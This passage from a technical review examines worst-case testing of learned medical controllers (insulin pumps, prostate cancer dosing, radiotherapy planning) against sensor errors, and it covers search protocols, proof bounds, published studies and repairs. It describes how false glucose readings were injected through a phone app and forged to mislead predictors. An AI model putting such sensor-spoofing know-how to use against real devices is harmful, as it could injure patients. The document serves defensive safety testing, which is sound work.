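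The researchers tried the method on four nonmedical systems: this collision-avoidance network, an aircraft formation task, a lunar lander, and a cart that balances a pole. They describe the failures as needing noise under 1% of each variable's range. The most fragile collision case needed 0.63%, but one set of cart-pole runs needed 1.6%, and the lowest figure given for the formation task is 7.1%.

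No failure in the four systems came from a single bad reading. In the two aircraft systems, most failures needed errors at more than three-quarters of the steps. In the formation and lander tasks, the largest error often came near the start, long before the crash. If insulin controllers behave similarly, tests that use only isolated bad readings would miss most failures.

Because this method finds the true minimum, testers can also use it to judge other searches. In the cart-pole runs where causing a failure took 1.6% noise, the trained adversary from 2021 first succeeded at 1.65% and succeeded every time at 2.5%. Two gradient-based methods that choose when to introduce errors did not succeed until 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on either of them would have rated the controller about eight or nine times as tolerant of noise as it was.

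The guarantee covers only one starting or ending state at a time. The researchers used Bayesian optimisation to choose among those states, so the overall minimum is again only an estimate. For collision avoidance, the Bayesian search approached the 0.63% minimum after about 110 runs, compared with more than 200 for random choices, but it often settled on the second-best case at 0.65%.

The number of paths also multiplies with each step, and the cart-pole runs stopped after 15 steps. Fifteen CGM readings cover only 75 minutes, while insulin can act for six hours. Insulin doses are continuous, so the method would need a simplified controller with a few dose levels. In the formation task, error sequences found using a simplified controller of that kind brought the aircraft close together when applied to the original controller, but never made them collide. Searching an insulin simulator backwards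 would be harder still, because running absorption in reverse magnifies small numerical errors.

### Lower and upper bounds

All the other methods give only a lower bound on the worst-case harm, namely the harm $H_{\text{found}}$ of the worst sequence they found. Verification gives an upper bound by proving that no permitted sequence can exceed some value $H_{\text{proved}}$:

$$H_{\text{found}} \le H^* \le H_{\text{proved}}$$

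The true worst case lies between the worst result the search has found and the limit we can prove. Suppose a search of the toy controller has found only the constant 15% error, which ends with glucose at 92 mg/dL. We can also prove a limit by hand. The recent average cannot be above 138 or the older one below 102, so the forecast cannot exceed 174 and glucose cannot end below 56. The true worst case is then somewhere between 92 and 56, so the tester does not know whether it is harmless or dangerous.

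A better search would close this gap, but sometimes the proven limit is lower than any permitted sequence can reach. If the error can change by only one percentage point between readings, the limit of 56 still holds, but no permitted sequence takes the patient below about 87. The limit is so much lower because the proof doesn't account for the cap on change and so includes sequences that the test forbids. Verification tools can also produce loose limits, because they replace the network with simpler bounds that are certain to contain its output, and the extra range those bounds allow can grow with each pass through the control loop.

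A general result in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues shows how loose a proof can be. It limits the loss of total reward to

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible in one step and $D$, between 0 and 1, is the most that a permitted error can shift the controller's action probabilities. With the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D$. But the total reward can never fall by more than $200\,R_{\max}$ in any case, so the formula tells us something new only if $D$ is below about 1%. For a controller that always gives the same dose for the same inputs, $D$ is 1 as soon as any error changes the dose at all.

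The same paper gives an example of a wide gap. One controller that played the video game Pong kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step gradient search, but the verification method could not guarantee any of its actions against errors of the same size. These two results don't show whether the controller was completely robust or quite fragile.

An upper bound also holds only within the model. A proof that a virtual patient's glucose stays above 70 applies only to the simulator's equations, with the meals and parameters the tester chose.

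### A search protocol

Most tests of medical controllers will produce only a lower bound, and its value depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. The tester should set the amount of computing before the search begins, because a developer who hopes for a pass has a reason to stop early. The simplest way to measure computing is to count simulations, including those used to train an adversary or build a substitute model. The competition's ten runs of 1,500 simulations are a reasonable starting point for black-box methods, but trained adversaries usually need far more. A tester comparing two controllers should use the same methods and number of simulations for both, because a weaker search can make one look safer.

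The tester should start with the errors that take the least computation to try, which are constant errors, slow drifts, and a period of readings that are too low followed by a period of readings that are too high. The next step is random sampling, with both independent errors and errors held at their limits for half an hour or more. The tester should then use at least two search methods that fail for different reasons, such as gradients through the simulation and an evolutionary search. The worst sequence each method finds can be a starting point for the others.

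Every method needs restarts from different random sequences, and the tester should report every result, not only the worst. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of finding the worst failure, ten restarts will still miss it about 11% of the time. A search is at least consistent when eight restarts out of ten end at the same harm, but if the worst result appears only once, the search may well have missed something worse.

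A controller with a known fault, already useful for checking the error limits, can also be a positive control for the search. The toy controller is a good first one because its true worst case is 56 mg/dL, so a search that stops at 92 has failed. A harder control is the learned controller with an added fault, such as a rule that gives the largest permitted dose whenever six low readings are followed by six high ones. If the search can't find that fault within its budget, its failure to find faults in the unaltered controller is little evidence that there are none. Finding the added fault is weaker evidence that the search works, because the next flaw may be harder to find.

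Finally, the tester should plot the worst harm found so far against the number of simulations, with one line for each method. If the lines are still rising when the budget runs out, the search stopped too soon. A flat line can mean either that the method has found the worst sequence or that it is stuck. On the toy controller, the reading-by-reading method reaches 92 with its first sequence and never improves. Random draws of errors at the limits take about 146 simulations on average to get below 70, and about 4,096 to reach 56. On a plot that ended after 50 simulations, the reading-by-reading method would probably appear to have found the worst sequence.

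### Signs of a weak search

The clearest warning that a search has missed the worst errors is that random errors do as much harm as the ones it found. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested a two-legged robot that scored 4,620 with accurate sensors. Errors found using the newly trained reward estimate lowered the score to 914, a loss of 80%. Random errors lowered it only to 4,480, the method guided by the leftover network to 4,589, and the search for the largest change in action to 4,469. A tester who used only those three methods would have estimated the loss from errors of this size at about 3%.

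Sometimes the optimised errors help the controller. In experiments by Li, Lv and colleagues, a Hopper controller trained to resist errors scored 2,101 without errors and 3,156 with errors generated by the leftover network. Leaving the readings unchanged gave a lower score, so the result does not show how badly the controller could perform in the worst case.

Another check is to run the search for longer and see whether the result changes. For their most robust game-playing controllers, the 2020 team increased the gradient search from 10 steps to 50 and found no further loss. This suggests that more steps would not have helped, although a different method might have.

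Constant errors offer a similar check. Any error set that caps only the size of each error includes them, so a search of that set should find a sequence at least as harmful as the worst constant error. Finding the worst constant error takes a few dozen simulations. If the search finds only less harmful sequences, the tester needs a better search before drawing any conclusion about the controller.

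When a search does no better than random sampling, the search may be weak, the controller may be robust, or the error limits may be too tight. Testers can narrow this down by running the search on the positive control, which has a planted flaw, and on the real controller with wider limits. If the search finds the planted flaw and beats random sampling on the real controller under the wider limits, the earlier tie was probably due to the controller or the original limits. If it never beats random sampling, the search is more likely the problem.

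## What published tests of medical controllers have found

Several research teams have tested medical controllers with bad inputs, but "attack" and "worst case" mean different things in different papers. Some teams picked a few sensor faults by hand, others drew errors at random, and a few used an adversary, though not always to choose sensor errors. Only a search for the most harmful errors estimates the worst-case harm $H^*$.

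### A learned insulin controller with a faulty sensor

In the most direct test, described in *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) fed readings from a malfunctioning glucose sensor to RL4BG, the insulin network of Fox and colleagues. They modelled gross failures, which they call denial of service, and subtle faults that are harder to notice but last longer. Either class of fault could come from an accident or from tampering.

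An earlier version of *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, 2026) concluded that controllers of this kind "may be vulnerable" to abnormal readings. The 2026 version drops the "may". Both versions call for training that prepares such controllers for bad readings.

The network's design suggests why a long, subtle fault could be dangerous. Its input covers four hours of glucose readings, so a fault that lasts four hours affects all of them and leaves no accurate reading for comparison. The record of past insulin is still correct, but training with ordinary sensor noise includes few cases where the glucose and insulin records disagree.

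Chang and colleagues describe denial of service as a worst-case malfunction, but the phrase refers to a class of fault, not to the most harmful error in a set of possible errors. Testing chosen faults shows only the effects of those faults, and a search might find a smaller error, or one with different timing, that does more harm.

### Conventional insulin controllers

Older tests of hand-written controllers provide a baseline. The overnight controller that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested had about 900 lines of rules, and an earlier version had done well in a trial with 45 patients. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a value and its trend from noisy readings, to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. The controller stops the pump if the forecast is 80 mg/dL or lower and gives extra insulin if it is 150 or higher. The result described earlier, in which the controller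 broke eight of the ten rules it was tested against, came from connecting this software to the glucose model from the UVA/Padova simulator.

On one simulated night, sensor error made the controller stop the pump for five minutes while the patient's glucose was around 400 mg/dL. Glucose was also above 180 for almost 95% of the time and above 300 for more than three hours, which broke two other rules. But the team blamed the prolonged high glucose on too little mealtime insulin. Their search varied 120 sensor errors together with seven numbers that described meals and insulin. A dinner with 150 grams of carbohydrate could come with anything from 7.5 to 30 units of insulin. The count of eight out of ten therefore overstates what sensor errors alone can do.

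The team's comparisons with no controller avoid part of this problem, because both runs have the same meals and mealtime insulin. In eight hours of searching, the team found eight violations in which time in range with the controller was less than 70% of time in range without it. In about 700 other simulations, they found no night when glucose rose above 300 with the controller but would have stayed below 180 without it. One possible reason is that a rule limits pump shut-off to three hours in total, which limits how much insulin the controller can withhold in response to false low readings.

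These searches drew errors at random and stopped at the first violation, so they show that a controller can break a rule but not how badly. In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan describe an earlier search, with similar limits, on a PID controller. It found violations of three of about six rules, but not of those against prolonged high or low glucose.

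### A proof that covers every error pattern

Chen and colleagues then proved results for a much simpler controller that hold for every error sequence in their error set. The controller switches between five preset insulin rates as the glucose reading crosses fixed thresholds. The virtual patient starts the night with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL and eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. For the next 12 hours, each reading can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL, and the errors can follow any pattern.

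Their program calculates a range certain to contain every state the patient could reach in five minutes, instead of simulating one night at a time. It widens the glucose range by 10 mg/dL in each direction to allow for sensor error and works out which insulin rates the controller could choose. It then follows each possibility for another five minutes, merging the results to keep their number manageable. After 144 rounds, the ranges cover the whole night. The calculation took a little over five minutes, and including sensor error added less than 40 seconds.

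The team tested two sets of insulin rates, and both kept glucose at or above 70 mg/dL for any sensor error within the limits. With the lower rates, the proof could not rule out glucose above 300 mg/dL, although no simulation reached that level. The higher rates kept glucose below 300. Neither set kept it between 70 and 180 for the last two hours of the night.

This is the only one of these tests to give an upper bound on harm from sensor errors, but the conditions were favourable. An error of 10 mg/dL is under 6% at a true glucose of 180, while the FDA's accuracy rules let almost 30% of readings between 70 and 180 be off by more than 15%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that calibration errors and faults can be much larger. They also used one set of patient parameters and a simplified meal model, and did not formally bound the error from that simplification.

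The controller was also easy to analyse. It makes no forecast, so a run of low readings followed by high ones cannot create a false trend. An error matters only if it moves the reading across a threshold, and then the controller can only switch to another preset rate. A proof would be much harder for a network that receives 48 readings and can give a meal-sized dose.

### A cancer drug controller with random blood-test errors

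The most detailed figures for a learned controller come from the prostate cancer study by Xie and colleagues. Their simulator tracks the number of cancer cells that are sensitive to the drug abiraterone, $S$, and the number that are resistant, $R$:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = r_S S\left(1 - \frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau} = r_R R\left(1 - \frac{\alpha S + R}{\kappa}\right)$$

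Here $\tau$ is time in days, $r_S$ and $r_R$ are growth rates, and $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells that the available space and nutrients can support. While the patient takes the drug, $u = 1$, and the limit for sensitive cells falls by 95% ($\lambda = 0.95$). The drug has no direct effect on resistant cells. A well-timed break in treatment can help because each sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would ($\alpha = 6$).

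Xie and colleagues took this model from an earlier study, which had fitted it to the PSA records of 32 patients. They used just over a million virtual patients to train a network with a memory of past visits, repeated the training three times, and tested the trained networks on 1,000 new virtual patients for up to 65 months. In the error test, every PSA reading had an independent random error of up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on the log scale, so it could be up to 22% too high or 18% too low.

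| Treatment rule | Months without progression, accurate PSA | Harm rate | Months without progression, random errors | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | – | 15.81 | – |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 28.4% | 16.46 | 43.8% |
| Learned controller | 50.35 | 0.2% | 32.96 | 14.4% |
| Learned controller, trained with errors | 45.94 | 0.1% | 44.49 | 2.0% |

The months are averages, and the harm rates are relative to continuous treatment, with a margin of three months.

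Random errors halved the learned controller's gain over continuous treatment, from 34.5 months to 17.2. AT50, the rule with fixed PSA thresholds, lost 95% of its gain. The learned controller lost more months than AT50 but still did twice as well and harmed a third as many patients. AT50 responds only to the latest PSA value, so a single bad reading can decide the treatment for a month, while the learned controller can also use data from earlier visits.

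The result for AT50 is hard to reconcile with the trial that the simulation is based on. In that trial, the median time to progression for 17 patients on AT50 was more than twice that of a separate group on continuous treatment, although their PSA tests must have had errors too. The trial was small, so luck may partly explain its result. The simulation's independent errors of up to 0.2, combined with its strict definition of progression, may also be harsher than the conditions in the trial.

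Retraining the controller with the same kind of errors recovered most of the loss, but it shortened the time without progression by 4.4 months when PSA readings were accurate. If fewer than about 28% of patients have such errors and the rest have accurate readings, the original controller gives the longer average time without progression. At 28%, where the two averages are about equal, the original would still harm about 4.2% of patients, compared with 0.6% for the retrained version. Anyone choosing between them has to decide how much average benefit to give up to protect the small group of patients the original would harm.

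The same pattern appeared in the 32 patients whose data the model was based on, even when the controllers were trained on a broad artificial population instead. With random errors, the ordinary controller averaged 26.85 months and the controller trained with errors averaged 42.08 months.

### How much worse chosen PSA errors could be

Xie and colleagues tested random PSA errors rather than errors chosen by an adversary. The fall from 50.35 months to 32.96 is an average over those random errors, and a worst-case search could find a much larger fall.

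An error of 0.2 on the log scale is just large enough to hide the 20% growth that counts as progression. If every reading is too low by that amount, AT50 always resumes the drug too late, and any patient whose tumour regrows during a break progresses in the first break. The simulator's own restart rule fails in the same way because it uses the same reading.

A random error hides a full 20% regrowth at only about 4% of visits, because it has to fall between −0.2 and −0.182 to do so. Smaller regrowth is easier to miss. If the tumour is exactly at its starting size, half of all random readings are below the threshold, and the tumour then has another month to grow. The random test therefore includes some of these delays, but almost never a long series of them.

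A single bad blood test could cause a long series of errors. Each reading is the current PSA divided by a measurement taken before treatment, so if that first measurement was 22% too high, every later reading will be 18% too low for as long as treatment lasts. Modeling the errors as independent at each visit leaves out this possibility.

The learned controller has some protection because it can restart the drug before the safety rule forces it to. In the model, a tumour that starts at half the maximum size and is made up almost entirely of sensitive cells can grow from 91% to 120% of its starting size in one 28-day break, so treatment has to resume by 91%. If the reading may be 18% too low, a controller that relied on the latest reading alone would have to restart at an apparent 75%. It would have to do this for every patient, so those with accurate readings would get shorter breaks. The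 loss from training against the worst PSA errors would therefore probably exceed the 4.4 months lost by training with random errors.

### An adversary that changed the disease

Xie and colleagues used a trained adversary that changed how the cancer behaved rather than the sensor readings. They created 32 versions of the disease, which differed in growth rates and in how strongly the two kinds of cell competed. Each month, the adversary picked the version that would shorten the time to progression most. In milder tests, it could choose in only some months, and the simulator picked a version at random in the others.

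When the adversary made a choice every month, patients under the ordinary learned controller averaged 17.46 months without progression, and 29.1% were harmed. AT50 averaged 11.65 months, less than the 12.72 months for continuous treatment. The best controller trained against such an adversary averaged 25.08 months and harmed 0.4% of patients. When PSA readings were accurate and the disease was as expected, this training shortened time without progression by only about two months.

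Training a controller against either PSA errors or changes in the disease only partly protected it against the other, so a good result in one of these tests is weak evidence about the other. With random PSA errors, a controller trained against changes in the disease averaged 38.65 months, compared with 32.96 for the ordinary controller and 44.49 for one trained with PSA errors. Under the full disease adversary, training with PSA errors raised the result only from 17.46 to 18.80 months.

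The disease adversary also exposed differences between training runs that ordinary testing missed. The three runs of the ordinary controller averaged 50.33, 50.32 and 50.40 months under normal conditions, so a tester had no reason to prefer one. Against the full adversary, they averaged 14.87, 15.97 and 21.53 months. The third may be more robust, or the adversary trained against it may have been weaker. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a trained adversary can miss the true worst case, so all these results may be too optimistic.

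### Errors in radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy planning shows how much a controller's design can affect the result, although it has no sensor in the loop. Planning software calculates how the beams should deliver dose to a tumour while sparing nearby organs. In *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer*, Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) trained a network to adjust nine of the software's settings. The network's input is 300 numbers that describe how much of the prostate, bladder and rectum receives each level of dose. At each step the network raises or lowers one setting, and the software calculates a new plan, which receives a score from 0 to 9.

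The team compared this network with an older one of their own. The new network assigns a probability to each possible adjustment, while the older one estimates the value of each and picks the highest. For 30 plans, they used the fast gradient sign method to change all 300 inputs by up to $\varepsilon$.

| Largest change to each input ($\varepsilon$) | Success against the new network | Success against the older network |
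|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 93.3% |

In one example, a change of 0.001, too small to see on a graph of the doses, made the older network choose a different adjustment. The plan's score then fell from 3 to 2.26 instead of rising to 4. The older network's two best options were usually close in estimated value, so a small change could reverse their order. In the new network, the leading option was on average 67 percentage points more probable than the next.

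The comparison between the networks is informative, but the success rates are weak evidence of how robust either one is. Against the older network, the measured rate fell from 100% at 0.01 to 93.3% at 0.1. The true rate cannot fall, because every change allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.1, so the method must have missed a successful change for at least two of the 30 plans. The method takes a single step, and Abrar and colleagues say that the new network needs stronger tests. With only 30 plans, the 0% result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

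They also never define success. If it means that the network chose a different adjustment, the patient may be no worse off, since several adjustments can improve the same plan and the network can correct a poor one at the next step. The final plan's score would measure harm better.

### Wrong glucose predictions

Some insulin apps use a neural network to predict glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead and then recommend a dose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues) studied whether false sensor readings could make such a network predict high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the false readings succeeded 100.0% of the time during fasting and 97.9% of the time after meals for the most vulnerable patients, but as little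 as 67.4% and 44.2% of the time for others.

The limits on sensor error were very loose. False readings could range from 125 to 499 mg/dL during fasting and from 180 to 499 after a meal. If true glucose is 90, the smallest permitted error is 35 mg/dL during fasting and 90 after a meal, and the largest is 409. These limits keep each reading physically possible, but they have little to do with the accuracy of a working sensor. Any useful predictor will forecast high glucose if its recent inputs are high enough. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that insulin controllers generally cannot tell a faulty reading from an accurate one.

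In data from 12 people, vulnerability varied between patients and tended to be lower in those whose records contained a higher proportion of normal readings. Twelve people are too few to establish a pattern, but the variation is a reason to report results for each patient as well as an average.

In the system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, a wrong prediction also cannot harm the patient until the app calculates a dose and the patient approves it. The tests used recorded glucose data, so a wrong prediction could not change the insulin dose or any later reading. The results therefore cannot show whether the next few predictions would have corrected the mistake or made it worse. To measure harm, a tester would have to connect the predictor and the dose calculation to a simulated patient.

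### The tests side by side

| Study | System | Permitted errors | Choice of errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Learned insulin controller | Gross failures and subtle, prolonged faults in the CGM | Fault types picked by hand | Vulnerable to abnormal readings |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Hand-written insulin controller | 20 mg/dL per reading, plus changes to meals and insulin | Random | Violations of 8 of 10 rules |
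| Chen and colleagues | Insulin controller with five preset rates | 10 mg/dL per reading, plus a range of meals and starting glucose | Proof for all patterns | Glucose between 70 and 300 mg/dL with the higher rates |
| Xie and colleagues, PSA test | Learned cancer drug controller | 0.2 per reading on a log scale | Random | Average time without progression down from 50.35 to 32.96 months |
| Xie and colleagues, disease test | The same controller | Changes in cell growth and competition | Trained adversary | Average time without progression down to 17.46 months |
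| Abrar and colleagues | Two learned radiotherapy planners | 0.001 to 0.1 on each of 300 inputs | One gradient step | Success on 0% to 53.3% of plans for one, 30.0% to 100% for the other |
| Elnawawy and colleagues | Glucose predictor | False readings of up to 499 mg/dL | Automated attack tool | Success rates from 44.2% to 100.0%, depending on the patient and meals |

The results in the last column measure different things, so readers cannot use them to rank the systems by safety. For example, a broken rule may mean five minutes without insulin, while a lost month means one fewer month that a patient lives without disease progression.

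None of these studies tested a learned insulin controller by searching for the worst CGM errors within limits based on the sensor's specifications. Each part of such a test appears in at least one study in the table. Chang and colleagues used a learned insulin controller, Chen and colleagues covered every pattern of sensor error within their limits, and Xie and colleagues trained an adversary and measured harm to each patient. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) also combines an adversary with a diabetes simulator, but its adversary changes the algorithm's chosen action, not the reading the algorithm receives. None of the studies tested an anaesthesia controller.

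The error limits are the weakest part of the insulin studies. The two that set a limit in mg/dL used round numbers, 10 and 20, at every glucose level. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues recognised this problem and planned to replace their 20 mg/dL limit with one based on clinical comparisons of CGM readings and laboratory blood glucose.

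## Checking a simulated failure, repairing the controller and testing again

A harmful error sequence shows that the controller can fail in simulation, but engineers must judge whether the same failure could happen with a real patient. Some failures depend on an unusual virtual patient, or on a part of the simulator that nobody has compared with real people. Changing the controller to fix one of these failures could make it work less well in ordinary use without protecting any real patients.

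### Could it happen to a patient?

The quickest check is to replay the sequence on the other virtual patients with the same meals. If the failure occurs in only one patient out of 100, the cause may be an unusual combination of parameters, while a failure in 60 points to a fault in the controller. A replay tends to understate the danger, though, because the search fitted the errors to one patient's physiology. A patient who absorbs insulin more slowly might be safe from that exact sequence but be harmed if the same errors occurred half an hour later. The tester should therefore also run a short new search on each patient, starting from the original sequence.

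If each run is slow, the tester can pick a few patients who span the population. Tivay, Bighamian and colleagues did this in *A Generative Approach to Testing the Performance of Physiological Control Algorithms* for a controller that gives fluid after blood loss. Their model, fitted to data from sheep, describes how physiological parameters vary together. They tested nine virtual subjects: the average subject, and two for each of the four main lines of variation, about 3.7 standard deviations either side of the average. The controller worked for all nine, although some needed so much fluid that the pump reached its limit. Nine such runs can estimate the average result and its spread, but they can miss a patient who is extreme in two ways at once, because each subject differs from the average along only one line.

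A second simulator helps show whether the failure depends on the first one's equations. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) injected the same kinds of fault into insulin systems on two simulators. The faults led to dangerous glucose levels in 38.3% of runs on one and 37.6% on the other. The similar totals are reassuring, but they don't show that the same faults did harm in both, which is what a tester needs to know about a particular fault sequence. The second simulator should use a different underlying model, because another version of the UVA/Padova model would repeat many of SimGlucose's assumptions.

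The tester then checks whether anyone has compared the model with real patients at the glucose levels where the simulated harm occurs. Data on very low glucose are scarce because researchers can't give volunteers dangerous overdoses of insulin. If a virtual patient's glucose drops below 54 mg/dL and ends at 10, the drop below 54 deserves attention, but the final value may mean little. A sensible rule is to stop scoring the run once glucose leaves the validated range.

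The tester next checks the device itself, which may never pass the false readings to the controller. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* that commercial sensors typically smooth their readings over 5 to 15 minutes and limit how fast the readings can change. Suppose a CGM reports the average of its last three five-minute measurements. The toy controller's worst pattern, six readings 15% low and then six 15% high, then reaches it in a weaker form, because the reported error takes three readings to climb from −18 to +18 mg/dL. If the tester repeats the search with the smoothing included, the worst final glucose is 62 mg/dL instead of 56, which is a milder failure but still a failure.

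Smoothing helps only with errors that arise before it, such as those caused by pressure on the sensor, and not with later ones, such as those caused by a fault in the phone app. The simulation therefore has to add each error at the point where the real fault would occur.

If the failure survives checking, the tester simplifies it, usually by correcting one false reading at a time, keeping the correction if the patient still comes to harm, and then reducing the size of the remaining errors. With the toy controller, each of the six recent errors lowers the final glucose by 6 mg/dL and each of the six older ones by 3 mg/dL. The tester can correct four of the older readings and the patient's glucose still falls to 68 mg/dL. The remaining errors are ten minutes of low readings followed by half an hour of high ones. A clinician or sensor engineer can judge this pattern much more easily than a night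 of 96 separate errors.

### How much to trust the simulator

A model's credibility is the extent to which the evidence justifies relying on it for a given purpose. In 2018 the American engineering society ASME published V&V 40, a standard for assessing credibility, and the FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modelling in device submissions takes a similar approach. The developer first states the question the model will help answer and exactly how the model will be used. The developer then rates the risk of relying on the model, which rises with the model's influence on the decision and with the harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence.

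Some of the evidence concerns whether the software solves its equations correctly. The standard calls this verification, a different use of the word from proving a controller safe. Bird and colleagues, for example, rewrote the UVA/Padova model to run minute by minute, and for 20 virtual adults its glucose values typically differed from the original's by about 0.4 mg/dL. This is good evidence that they reproduced the equations, but both versions could be wrong about a real patient in the same way. Validation checks for such errors by comparing the model's output with measurements from people or animals. The developer must also show that those measurements came from conditions close enough to the intended use.

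In worst-case testing, it is hardest to establish that the simulator is accurate for a patient who receives repeated overdoses in response to false readings. The FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator for preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments, but that does not show it is accurate in this situation. Records of accidental overdoses would be more relevant evidence than records of ordinary days.

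The risk from an inaccurate simulator also depends on how the tester uses the result. Repairing a controller to fix a failure that wouldn't happen in reality wastes work and may make the controller slightly more cautious. The risk is greater when a search that finds no failures replaces evidence from patients, because a dangerous controller may then reach them. A simulator therefore needs to be more credible when it is used to approve a controller than when it is used to find failures to repair.

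### The failure on real hardware

The last check uses real devices around a virtual patient. Bird and colleagues built a test bench for insulin systems. Two pumps mix a glucose solution with a salt solution, adjusting the mixture every minute to match the virtual patient's glucose. A commercial continuous glucose monitor (CGM) measures the mixture and sends its readings through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller with hand-written rules. The simulator receives the dose and computes the next glucose value. It keeps the true glucose separate from the sensor's reading, as a worst-case test requires.

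Bird and colleagues then used a phone app to overwrite the sensor's readings with higher ones for part of the run. The average error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and OpenAPS gave more insulin than in the normal runs. They say that sensors typically shut down when their readings are anomalous or change too quickly, but this one did not. When the app briefly stopped overwriting the readings, accurate ones came through again, so the sensor was still working.

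The team repeated the experiment three times, with one virtual adult, one 60-gram meal and an error designed by hand. It found an increased dose but did not measure any resulting harm. Still, it shows that false readings can pass through a real sensor's software and change the treatment. A tester who wants to dismiss a failure because the sensor would reject the false readings should therefore show that it does when the error enters by the same route.

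The bench was not designed to reproduce physical faults, such as pressure on the sensor or a sensor coming loose. It also runs in real time, so simulating an eight-hour night takes eight hours. It is therefore worth using only for failures that the faster checks haven't ruled out.

### Limits on the dose

The simplest repair is to lower the cap on each dose. But a cap low enough to make a dose for a falsely detected meal harmless would also block the correct dose for a real meal, so engineers have looked for limits that depend on the situation.

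Venugopalan and colleagues run two controllers side by side in GlucOS. A neural network proposes a dose, and so does a simple PID controller that responds only to present conditions. Over any three hours, the network may exceed the simple controller by no more than three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin. With five-minute steps and a background rate of $b$ units an hour, the rule is roughly

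$$\sum_{k=t-35}^{t}\left(a_k - a_k^{\text{simple}}\right) \le 3b$$

where $a_k$ is the dose given and $a_k^{\text{simple}}$ is the simple controller's proposal. If the network expects a meal that never comes, the pump can withhold background insulin while the body's own glucose production uses up the excess.

In tests on 21 virtual patients, the team multiplied the network's doses by ten. Average time in range fell from 88% to zero without the limit and to 78% with it. With normal doses, the limit had a cost:

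| Age group | Time in range, network alone | Network with limit | Simple controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 86.6% | 85.4% | 77.3% |
| Adolescents | 85.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Adults | 93.5% | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The network kept nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over the simple controller in adults and children, but only about an eighth in adolescents. An average over all patients would hide this difference.

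These tests corrupted the network's doses but not the sensor readings. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the CGM, and the simple controller reads the same CGM as the network. If the CGM reads 60 mg/dL too high, the simple controller's dose also rises, which raises the limit. The rule still helps because it caps the patient's insulin at the simple controller's dose plus $3b$. The tester can therefore concentrate on how sensor errors affect the simple controller, a formula with three weights that is far easier to analyse than a network.

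Accounting for active insulin is a less disruptive repair. It has little downside when the readings are accurate, but as in the toy controller, it blocks only the repeat doses, not the first. OpenAPS already subtracts active insulin, and false readings still raised its doses in bench tests.

### Detecting a faulty sensor

A fault detector predicts the next reading from earlier readings and doses, and rejects the actual reading if the difference is too large. The adversary can still use any error that keeps this difference below the detector's threshold, so adding a detector only shrinks the set of errors to search.

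Suppose a detector for the toy controller rejects any change of more than 15 mg/dL between readings. This blocks the sudden jump in the error from 18 too low to 18 too high, so an engineer who replayed the old sequence would conclude that the repair had worked. But the error can rise by the same amount in three smaller steps, and a new search finds a sequence that brings the patient to about 60. A tighter threshold would block that sequence too, but it would also reject accurate readings after a meal, when glucose can rise by 3 mg/dL a minute, or 15 between readings, and the patient needs insulin.

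Ordinary life produces many false alarms of this kind. GlucOS compares the patient's glucose with the effect expected from recent insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the pump stops, and after two hours the system hands control to the user. In 90 days of use by one person, this check was triggered 9% of the time. No episode lasted longer than 65 minutes. In the one week that the team reviewed by hand, exercise explained all five episodes that lasted half an hour or more.

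The check looks for unexpected falls, so pressure on the sensor could set it off and stop the pump. A slow upward drift in the readings would be more dangerous but causes no such fall. The team also proved that the check works as intended when sensor errors stay within the manufacturer's bounds. That guarantee depends on the bounds being true maximums, not just percentiles from an accuracy study.

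### A fallback controller

Some designs keep a simpler controller in reserve. Phan, Grosu and colleagues tried this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) on a simulated artificial pancreas, where the fallback controller turns the insulin pump off. Before each dose, a separate program checks whether glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) if the pump were turned off after that dose. If not, it turns the pump off immediately. While the pump is off, the neural network that normally sets the doses keeps proposing them. The patient doesn't receive these doses, but further training penalises the dangerous ones. The network regains control once a simulation shows that it would not soon trigger the fallback again.

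The team deliberately undertrained the network, and in all 1,000 test runs it reached a state from which the fallback could not recover. After retraining, it did so in none. Starting with such a poor network makes a large improvement easier to achieve, and the test also used only a simple linear model of the patient.

The program also had access to the patient's true state. With a real CGM that reads 30 mg/dL too high, it could predict a low of 75 mg/dL when the true low will be nearer 45. A sensor that reads too low can also cause harm by keeping the pump off for hours, which leads to the high glucose that made the 2025 sensor recall so serious.

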